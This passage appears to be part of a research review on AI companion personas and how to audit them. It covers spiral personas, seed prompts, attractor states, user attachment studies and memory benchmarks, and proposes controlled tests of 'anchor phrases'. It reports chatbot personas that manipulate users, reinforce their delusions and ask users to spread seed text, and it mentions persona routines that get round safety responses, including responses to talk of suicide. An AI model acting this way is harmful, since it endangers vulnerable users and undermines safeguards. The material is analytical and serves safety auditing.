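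Moore and colleagues also found in their logs that messages expressing romantic interest or friendship tended to come before much longer stretches of conversation. These messages often appeared close to ones in which the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Such messages might keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed might prompt them.

### Spiral personas and seed prompts

In 2025, some users began spreading personas to strangers. Adele Lopez read hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts for *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. Users reported that their AI had "awakened", then posted its manifestos, often about spirals, recursion and consciousness. Lopez calls these characters "spiral personas". They became common in early April 2025, mostly on GPT-4o, and Lopez suspects that an update to that model on 27 March was the cause.

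Two kinds of text helped the personas spread. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out this type of persona in anyone's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and they produced something suitable about half the time. A "spore" stores the details of one persona so that it can reappear later. It is much like a companion user's persona file, and the main difference is that some people distribute spores widely.

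The cases Lopez describes overlap only partly with companion communities. Many of these relationships became romantic, but Lopez was surprised to find that using AI for romantic or sexual role-play did not seem to make someone more likely to develop a spiral persona. The best predictors seemed to be heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or neurodivergence, and an interest in mysticism.

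Lopez considers whether the personas are friends with understandable wishes, parasites that benefit from harming their users, or enemies preparing a takeover. Lopez thinks that most are probably parasites, mainly because they reinforce users' false beliefs, but that this behaviour emerged without a plan. A later post, *Persona Parasitology*, examines what the comparison with parasites would predict.

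One commenter objects that the post says too little about the humans, whom the commenter sees as misguided altruists. People who believe that a sentient being needs help will naturally post its messages, just as Christians share the Bible because they believe it. Lopez replies that good motives don't make a persona harmless, and that an ant infected with a mind-altering fungus might feel happy too. The commenter better explains how the texts spread, since somebody has to decide to post them. Lopez's reply addresses only whether the result does harm.

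Another commenter compares seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. A prion passes on very little information, because the other protein could already fold that way. A seed might trigger a character that the model could already produce. Lopez's own evidence fits this idea. Some users were upset to find that other people had the same "insights" and thought someone had leaked or stolen them, so the themes had probably arisen separately.

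A third commenter had asked an AI to condense its persona into a "personality sigil", and reported that this text recreated the persona on Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi. Models that reason before answering tended to drop the character. The sigil might have conveyed the persona to the other models, or all these models might share a similar mystical character. Only the commenter judged whether the persona had reappeared, and they described having spent months in a trance-like state with grandiose delusions.

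Lopez's method may also overstate the personas' tendency to encourage their own spread, because a search of Reddit finds only those whose users post about them. Estimates differ even within this group. Lopez calls persona-led projects, such as websites and manifestos, "very consistent", but CivAI's *Parasitic AI* puts them at about 30% of cases. It also quotes a Reddit user who joked, "We are being used as copy and paste bots".

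Some of the manifestos are meant to enter the training data of future models. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a case that suggests a small amount of text can influence chatbots. In 2024, academics invented an eye condition and posted two obviously bogus papers about it, and chatbots later told users that the condition was real. But a chatbot that repeats a false fact when asked about it won't necessarily adopt a new character unprompted.

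Models can also write seeds themselves. Researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a "bliss" persona and gave it ordinary openings, such as one about a fellowship in nonprofit leadership. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reproduces one output, which included the seed text "I am the Spiral, and I remember" and a request that readers share it. No user had asked for this, although the researchers had chosen the persona.

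### Where conversations settle

If a model tends to drift towards a certain style, two users could end up with similar companions without sharing a prompt. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, by Ko and Geiping, tested for attractors, meaning regions of style and content where a model's conversations tend to end up whatever the topic. Models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with either a copy of themselves or a different model.

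When models talked to copies of themselves, the conversations started out alike but gradually came to differ by model. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did. The conversations also diverged by model when the researchers removed the roles of supporter and opponent. Repeat runs of selected debates ended similarly.

One of their statistics is less convincing. For each model, they divided the average squared distance between its endings and those of the nearest other model by the spread of its own endings. They took any score above 1 as a sign of separation, and the scores ran from 1.50 to 4.08. But the distance between two sets of endings already includes the spread of both:

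score = (own spread + other model's spread + squared distance between centres) ÷ own spread

The score is therefore above 1 even if the two sets overlap completely, and it is 2 if their spreads are also equal. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The repeated debates and the differences in style are better evidence that each model has its own tendencies.

Ko and Geiping also measured how far a model moved towards its partner:

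α = (m − a) · (b − a) ÷ ‖b − a‖²

Here a and b are where two models end up when each talks to itself, and m is where the first ends up when it talks to the second. α is 0 if the first model did not move towards its partner and 1 if it moved the whole way. The average α was 0.27 for Claude Haiku and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. If models respond to people in a similar way, some would reflect the same user more closely than others would.

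The best-known attractor resembles spiralism. Anthropic reported that in over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages. Lopez believes this "spiritual bliss" and the spiral personas are the same phenomenon. That would help explain why the companions of people who have never met sound alike, and why a seed can work without containing much information.

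Companion users may credit a prompt for a style that the model would have produced without it. In Roytburg and Ippolito's experiment, the model was easier to recognise than the persona, which suggests that this risk is real. Ko and Geiping's results are less direct evidence, because they studied models debating policy with other models and did not test the full GPT-4o.

### How a new chatbot becomes familiar

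Users may also come to see a new chatbot as they saw the old one just by spending time with it. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 American users of Replika or Character.AI about their companions, then invited some of these users to chat once a week for four weeks with Study Bot, a plain chatbot built on GPT-4.1. Its short system prompt instructed it to be an AI companion, listen and keep its answers brief. It could draw on earlier sessions, but it had no persona file and no information about the user's own companion.

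In the first week, 110 people took part, and 84 remained in the fourth. After each chat, they rated Study Bot on the same 22 measures they had used for their own companion. The table shows how much higher they had rated their own companion than Study Bot on five of these measures, most of which used seven-point scales.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to think and act | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
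| User's engagement | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Ability to feel | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

People's views of their own companion strongly predicted their views of Study Bot. The gap widened in the second week and began to narrow in the third. Hwang and colleagues conclude that 16 of the 22 measures converged during the study, meaning that the gap was narrowing. Nine measures still differed significantly in the fourth week. They predict that most of the converging gaps would have closed by the fifth to eighth session, but this extrapolates well beyond the four weeks they observed.

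The dropouts may have affected the result too, since people who disliked Study Bot had more reason to leave. The study also had no comparison group of people without companions, who might have warmed to the chatbot just as quickly.

These findings weaken two common kinds of evidence that a companion has been restored. A user who feels an immediate connection after moving a companion to a new model may be carrying over feelings from the old one. If the companion seems wrong in the second week but better in the third, the user may credit a rewritten file when they have only got used to the new model. A fairer test would compare the restored companion with a plain chatbot the user has known for just as long.

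But Study Bot did not simply replace anyone's companion. In the last week, it still scored 0.81 points lower on the measure of intensity, which included statements such as "My AI companion is irreplaceable to me". Hwang and colleagues also did not ask whether Study Bot seemed to be the same character. People can feel equally close to two friends without confusing them, so similar ratings do not prove that users can't recognise a particular persona.

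### Does the model only reflect its user?

P11 told Lee and colleagues that companion users fall into two camps. One says the AI is just a machine and "only reflects what you put into it". The other thinks there is "a little bit more", though nobody knows exactly what.

There is good evidence for reflection. Lopez found some personas that opposed spiralism and seemed to mirror their users' opinions. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examined the AI agents on Moltbook whose posts persuaded many people that machines were becoming conscious. It found that this story came mainly from humans working through the agents, and that the material behind it was concentrated where human influence was greatest.

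But a model contributes more than its user puts in. Stroganov's models wrote whole characters for themselves with no user present. Some companions disagree with their users or call them out, and P3 credited a companion with influencing a decision to leave a religion. Members who sense something beyond their own input are right that it exists, but it could come from training rather than from a self. Several of the more technically minded interviewees described their companions roughly this way, as patterns of behaviour drawn from the training data.

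P2 was not satisfied with that answer and asked whether "you could distill a human into a pattern of behaviours" too. The challenge is reasonable, because describing something as a pattern doesn't settle whether it has experiences. None of these studies tested for experience, and a companion's own statements can't settle this when both its training and its user encourage it to sound like a person.

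The communities have trouble discussing this together. P4 said that people who raise "emergent behaviour" on Reddit are often told they are mentally ill and should "go touch grass". Many of them now talk elsewhere, so each camp hears less about companion behaviour that its own theory doesn't explain.

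## What could auditors learn from these communities?

Companion users already do part of an auditor's work when they compare a reply with what they remember, post about it and ask whether anyone else has noticed the same thing. Some of their reports were right when the provider's own tests had not yet found anything. Auditors could repeat these comparisons under controlled conditions, which users seldom do.

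### Users as auditors

Shen and colleagues named this kind of work in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021). They analysed several cases in which users found harmful behaviour in systems they used every day, and argued that people can do this even without understanding the algorithm. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) explains why experts miss some of what users find. Certain failures appear only when people use a system in ways the experts didn't anticipate, and others look harmful only to someone who knows the context.

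Researchers have since built tools for such audits, mostly for image generators. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes MIRAGE, which shows users the output of several models side by side, and WeAudit, which divides an audit into exploring, inspecting, reflecting, reporting, discussing and verifying. Members of companion forums do a lot of the first five. Verifying is harder because a member who replies "mine too" has a different companion, different instructions and a different history.

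Auditors can use even unverified complaints as leads. *AISPA* (2026), a proposal for auditing system prompts from the user's point of view, treats confusion and unexpected behaviour as possible signs of harm. If a user posts that their companion feels different, an auditor knows where to look, even if the user has guessed the wrong cause.

Companion users also have much longer records than laboratories do. Lu and colleagues measured drift in simulated conversations that ran to 15 turns. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) released ten people's conversations with a companion app, the longest of which has 12,627 messages over 115 days. Length matters for safety as well as style. Kaicheng Shen, Li and colleagues simulated 12,960 person-days of companion use by children and other young people, and found that short tests systematically underestimated the risks.

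Some users keep records intended for auditing. In *Layered Observation of Persona Drift in Long-Running LLM Companions* (2026), an independent researcher describes about 78 days with a single companion and tries to distinguish faults in its specification from drift in its persona. The report has no comparison companion, so it describes kinds of change better than it explains them.

People who have used a companion for a long time notice small differences in it. P11 noticed when a companion became slightly less poetic, a change few standard tests would look for. Users also put a model into more situations than a test team could list. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* notes that no fixed group of auditors can cover everything people might type, and that having to invent harmful content burdens volunteers. Companion users could avoid much of that burden by reporting what happened in chats they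 were having anyway.

An open call for reports would attract false ones, though. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, most responses were spam, and many of these gave ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini as the companion's name.

The most valuable thing a user can give an auditor is a record of the companion from before a change. With a template by flamekeptfox in *When Platforms Shift or Access Gets Lost*, users ask the companion to name its "registers", such as playful or serious, describe when each one appears, and say which traits would have to survive "a bad model update". Because the answers are self-descriptions, they are weaker evidence than ordinary replies. But a list of registers would help an auditor choose situations to test, since a companion might keep its serious manner after an update and lose its playful one.

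### What current companion audits measure

*Best Friends, Not Forever* (Venkit and colleagues, July 2026), the audit that scores a companion's role and memory separately, comes closest to testing what companion users complain about. Its test, ANCHOR (unrelated to users' anchor phrases), covers 2,008 conversations with 27 personas, four models and three memory settings. The companions scored 44.4% on trajectory accuracy, which concerns how things develop over time. According to Behnam and colleagues, the companions' recall of the user's state was close to chance under every memory setting.

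No memory setting reliably helped, which is discouraging for people who spend hours maintaining memory documents, although a file pruned by hand may work differently from the researchers' settings. The models' answers to personality questionnaires also didn't match their behavior, much as in Zhang and colleagues' interviews with characters, so an auditor shouldn't accept a companion's description of its own personality as proof that the personality has returned.

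ANCHOR's conversations were simulated, and the real ones in *RealCompanion* suggest a problem with simulated tests of memory. Test writers usually plant a fact early in a conversation and ask about it later, so every question depends on an earlier message. In a random sample of the messages people sent, only 3.4% depended on anything outside the current thread. For those messages, the furthest thing needed was typically 2,157 messages back.

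A companion could therefore lose its entire long-term memory and still answer most messages normally. An auditor who sampled messages at random would need about 4,400 of them to find 150 that tested long-term memory:

150 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 4,400

It makes more sense to choose the memory questions deliberately and report them separately. The 3.4% is a rough guide, because it comes from ten people on one app, three of whom contributed no such messages.

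Behnam and colleagues also found that models mention the past more often when it is labelled as memory. They gave a model the same ten earlier messages under two headings. The model referred to the past more often under "retrieved memories" than under "earlier turns from this chat", by 10 to 14 percentage points, even when the new message didn't call for it. A persona file with a section headed "Our memories" might have the same effect. The user could take the extra references as a sign that the companion had recognised them. Judges should therefore give credit only for a correct and relevant memory, not for merely mentioning the past.

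Users can also fail to notice when a companion's memory is not working. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) compared what a companion said about itself with users' ratings and the software's own records over a month. Two of the companion's three memory layers never merged any new material, but it kept talking fluently and gave no sign of the fault. Users rated its memory at or above the midpoint of the scale. The researchers could find the fault only because they had the records.

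Warmth can mislead a judge too. *CompanionBench* (2026) tests companions in Chinese and English and tries to separate warmth from substance. For example, it checks whether a companion knows when to challenge someone rather than agree. Models built for role play were the most immersive but ranked near the bottom. The benchmark is based on de-identified real conversations, but its sessions last only 20 turns, which *CompanionBench* acknowledges is too short for the depth of disclosure that develops in longer relationships.

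In audits that simulate the user, the simulated user can also drift. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) reports 1,674 exchanges between simulated users and Replika. An automatic checker rejected 25.5% of the simulated users' draft messages because they were out of character, off topic or inconsistent with the conversation. In a sample of 100 messages, the checker's decisions matched human ratings 93% of the time. Without such a check, an auditor might blame the companion for a change that began with the simulated user.

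### Turning an anchor phrase into a test

Suppose a user says that a certain phrase brings a companion back after a model update. An auditor could test this in five steps:

1. Before the update, choose a fixed set of ordinary messages, send them to the old model several times, and save every reply.
2. After the update, load the same persona file into a new chat on a fixed snapshot of the new model.
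3. Assign each chat at random to receive the anchor phrase, a filler message of the same length, or no intervention.
4. Send one of the fixed messages and save the reply.
5. Have judges compare the reply with examples from the old model, without telling them which replies followed the phrase.

Auditors can use the filler to measure how much of the benefit comes from just interrupting the conversation. When Ding and colleagues tried their anchor on tasks with strict formatting rules, compliance rose by 8.1 percentage points, but a message with the same structure and no mention of the persona worked just as well. For a companion, the filler could be a friendly remark that the user and companion have never used before.

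The judges should see only the reply to the fixed message, because the companion's answer to the phrase itself would make it easy to tell which chats had received it. The user is probably the best judge of the companion's voice, but a user who hopes the phrase works should be paired with at least one judge who has no stake in the result.

Restoration measures how much of the lost ground the phrase recovers:

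restoration = (score after the phrase − score after the update) ÷ (original score − score after the update)

In an invented example, judges score a companion's replies from 0 to 1. The average is 0.80 before the update and 0.50 after it. It then rises to 0.68 with the phrase, or to 0.56 with filler.

- Phrase: (0.68 − 0.50) ÷ (0.80 − 0.50) = 60%
- Filler: (0.56 − 0.50) ÷ (0.80 − 0.50) = 20%

The user would see the companion recover more than half of what it had lost. But any message of the same length would have produced about a third of that improvement, so the phrase's content could explain the remaining 40 percentage points.

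The measure is unreliable when the update barely changed the score. If the score fell from 0.80 to 0.78 and the phrase raised it to 0.79, restoration would be 50%, even though a difference of 0.01 is probably noise. The auditor should first check how much the scores vary when nothing has changed. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026), which studied whether life events alter a simulated personality, did this by repeating its questionnaire with no event in between. The answers moved by an average of 0.025 to 0.080 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model.

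People tend to save the replies they love, which make a bad baseline because they would score higher than the old companion usually did. If the favourites in the invented example averaged 0.90 instead of 0.80, restoration with the phrase would appear to be 45%, even though the updated companion's replies were the same. The auditor therefore needs every reply to the fixed messages, including the dull ones.

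### How many chats would it take?

An auditor can also ask for a yes-or-no verdict on whether each chat sounds like the companion. Behnam and colleagues' results favour this approach. Their AI judge's yes-or-no verdicts matched people's well (a kappa of 0.804, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), but its ratings of replies on a scale matched less well (0.545).

Suppose the companion sounds right in 60% of chats with filler and 75% with the phrase. These are success rates, which are different from the restoration percentages above. The usual standards are a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of chats needed in each group is roughly:

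n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 150

With three groups, that makes 450 chats. If the phrase raised the success rate to only 70%, the auditor would need about 350 chats in each group. The auditor could run them all with software that sends messages directly to the model.

Each trial should be a separate chat, because replies in the same conversation influence one another. Even 150 chats with one companion would only show whether the phrase works for that companion. To learn whether anchor phrases work in general, an auditor would need to test many companions and count each as a single case. Two of the ten relationships in *RealCompanion* supply 73% of the messages, so Behnam and colleagues report averages across people as well as across messages. One volunteer who provided most of the chats could similarly skew the results of a companion audit.

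Once the basic test works, the auditor could add other remedies. The specific corrections that Leins and colleagues found most effective would be an obvious choice.

### Scoring voice, values, memory and safety separately

A single score could hide a failure. A companion might regain its jokes but forget a bereavement, or remember everything and stop disagreeing with its user. At least four scores would be useful:

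| Score | Possible test | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Compare replies to everyday messages with saved examples | The user and blind judges |
| Values | Give the companion a choice, such as whether to praise a bad plan | Blind judges, using the persona file |
| Memory | Ask about real shared events, and about one that never happened | Anyone with the record |
| Adherence to safety limits | Send the same risky messages with and without the phrase | A safety specialist, using the provider's rules |

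The invented event in the memory test matters because a companion that says yes to everything would otherwise get full marks.

Existing experiments show why these scores can diverge. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran long conversations about a character, the models got worse at tasks specific to that character, while the general quality of their replies moved towards what they produced without a persona. An average of the two scores would have been hard to interpret.

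*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines an AI agent that lost the privileged instructions tying it to its persona, while descriptions of that persona remained in the conversation. After an exchange that directly contradicted the persona, the agent seemed to return to speaking as the character. The researchers test separately whether this apparent recovery means the agent has resumed the role. Companion users face the same uncertainty when their companion uses the right name and speaks in the first person as the character.

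Comparison tasks help identify what has failed. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) asked agents to describe themselves, covering a set number of details, and to write a matching description of a project. The agents scored 66.4% for fidelity when describing themselves and 90.6% when describing the project. From the first task alone, an auditor might have concluded that the agents struggled with long lists of details. However, the study had only one response per condition, and the difference in role between speaking for a project and describing oneself may explain some of the gap.

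Auditors shouldn't use the restoration formula to measure safety. If an older model missed signs of a crisis and its replacement catches them, a phrase that "restores" the old safety score has made the companion more dangerous. Auditors should instead report how often each version keeps to the safety limits, and whether the phrase changes that. This matters because a routine could recover 60% of a companion's voice with no loss of safety, or it could do so by making the model ignore warnings of self-harm.

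### What audits need from providers

The test requires running the old model, which is no longer possible for the GPT-4o of summer 2025. Providers could keep a dated snapshot of each model available for a period after replacing it, even if only to approved auditors.

A model snapshot is only part of the product. When an auditor calls a model directly, the system prompt, memory and routing may differ from those in the app. Direct calls help isolate the effect of the model's weights, but a phrase that works in them could fail in ChatGPT, so a complete audit would test the model both directly and in the app.

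Auditors testing in the app need to know which model wrote each reply. An affectionate phrase might be more likely than filler to trigger routing to a safety model. The phrase would then appear to make the companion colder, when the replies to the phrase and the replies to filler had come from different models. The notes that ChatGPT has sometimes shown under rerouted replies would help if they appeared every time and auditors could export them with the chat.

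Change notices would help people interpret complaints. TIME (2026) reported that Anthropic had described Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "less emotive and less positive than other recent Claude models". Someone who moved a companion to that model and found it less warm would have good reason to suspect the model before rewriting the persona file. But a description published at launch can't cover later edits to the system prompt.

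Neumann and colleagues note that making those prompts public could expose proprietary methods and help people get around safeguards. But most of the 109 people they surveyed wanted more transparency, and developers rarely report any systematic evaluation of what their prompts do. As a compromise, providers could publish a version number and date for every edit. Auditors could then compare chats from before and after each edit without reading the prompt itself.

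Auditors need separate records of what a system's memory does. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, by Dash, Das and colleagues, found that ChatGPT's process for creating memories remains opaque. *Where the Evidence Lives* recommends that a system report whether its memory processes have run. Such reports could also spare companion users from rewriting a character when the only problem is that the service has stopped saving memories.

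### What audits owe the communities

Auditors can't use companion users' posts as test material without considering the communities that wrote them. Lee and colleagues asked three community moderators to review and approve their survey. For two of the forums, the researchers removed some questions about how human a companion seemed because of concerns that they implied AI is conscious. They also called participants "individuals" because the communities felt that "user" belittled their experience.

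The researchers' other precautions would also suit an audit. They changed companions' names and other identifying details, let two participants who wanted credit appear under their real names, and invited interviewees to comment on a draft. Interviewees can't veto a finding, but they may notice that the researchers have mistaken a private joke for a fault.

Chat logs need more care than interviews, because people tell companions about their health, their families and their worries. Everyone in *RealCompanion* consented to the release. Behnam and colleagues replaced names and had a model rewrite every message, but they still warn that "removing identifiers does not remove authorship". The company that held the data approved the work through its own ethics committee, with no outside review board, which is weak protection for such intimate material.

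Rewriting can preserve what people said and much of how they said it, but it can also lose the exact pet name or odd punctuation that a test of voice may depend on. It might be better to run the comparison on the user's own computer and send the auditor only the scores. Other researchers couldn't then check the replies, so some volunteers would need to agree to share a few of them.

Consent should cover the experiment itself. An auditor would normally make copies of a companion, leave some without help and delete them afterwards. Some people will see this as ordinary testing, but others may object out of respect for the companion. Auditors should tell everyone about the copies before they agree, and let them refuse without having to defend their beliefs.

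OpenAI prohibits unsolicited safety testing, so volunteers who try risky messages on ChatGPT for an auditor might lose the companions being studied. Auditors should run the safety tests on their own accounts, with the provider's permission.

Auditors should not publish wording that gets around a safeguard. They can describe the type of method, how often it worked and on which version, and give the exact text to the provider. Withholding the text makes the result harder for outsiders to reproduce, but published wording might reach people in crisis long before the provider fixes the problem. Even careful researchers can easily publish such wording. Lee and colleagues' paper includes a code word that one participant used in place of a term that would otherwise trigger a safety response.

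### Would reporting a routine get it blocked?

Companion users have a good reason to refuse to help with an audit. A provider that learns how people restore their companions may block the method, so users who helped could lose a relationship, while the auditor gets a paper and the provider gets a safer product.

The risk depends on what the routine does. A provider has little reason to block a phrase that only reminds the model to be dry and teasing, but it has strong reason to act on one that stops the model from responding to talk of suicide. An auditor who found a phrase of the second kind could hardly justify keeping it secret. The difficult cases are routines that do both, or that the provider dislikes for another reason, such as that they encourage attachment.

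Separate scores might help providers block persona instructions more selectively. If an audit showed that one line of a persona file restored the companion's voice and another weakened the safety limits, the provider could block only the second. Without that information, a blanket block is easier. The provider might still choose a blanket block, and an auditor has no power to prevent it.

Before anyone hands over a routine, auditors should say what they will report, to whom, and whether the volunteer can withdraw the routine later. They could agree to keep harmless routines confidential and publish only combined results, with an exception for serious safety failures. Some people will still decline, and the routines they withhold are likely to include those that most weaken a provider's limits. An audit based on volunteers would therefore probably make folk steering look safer than it is.
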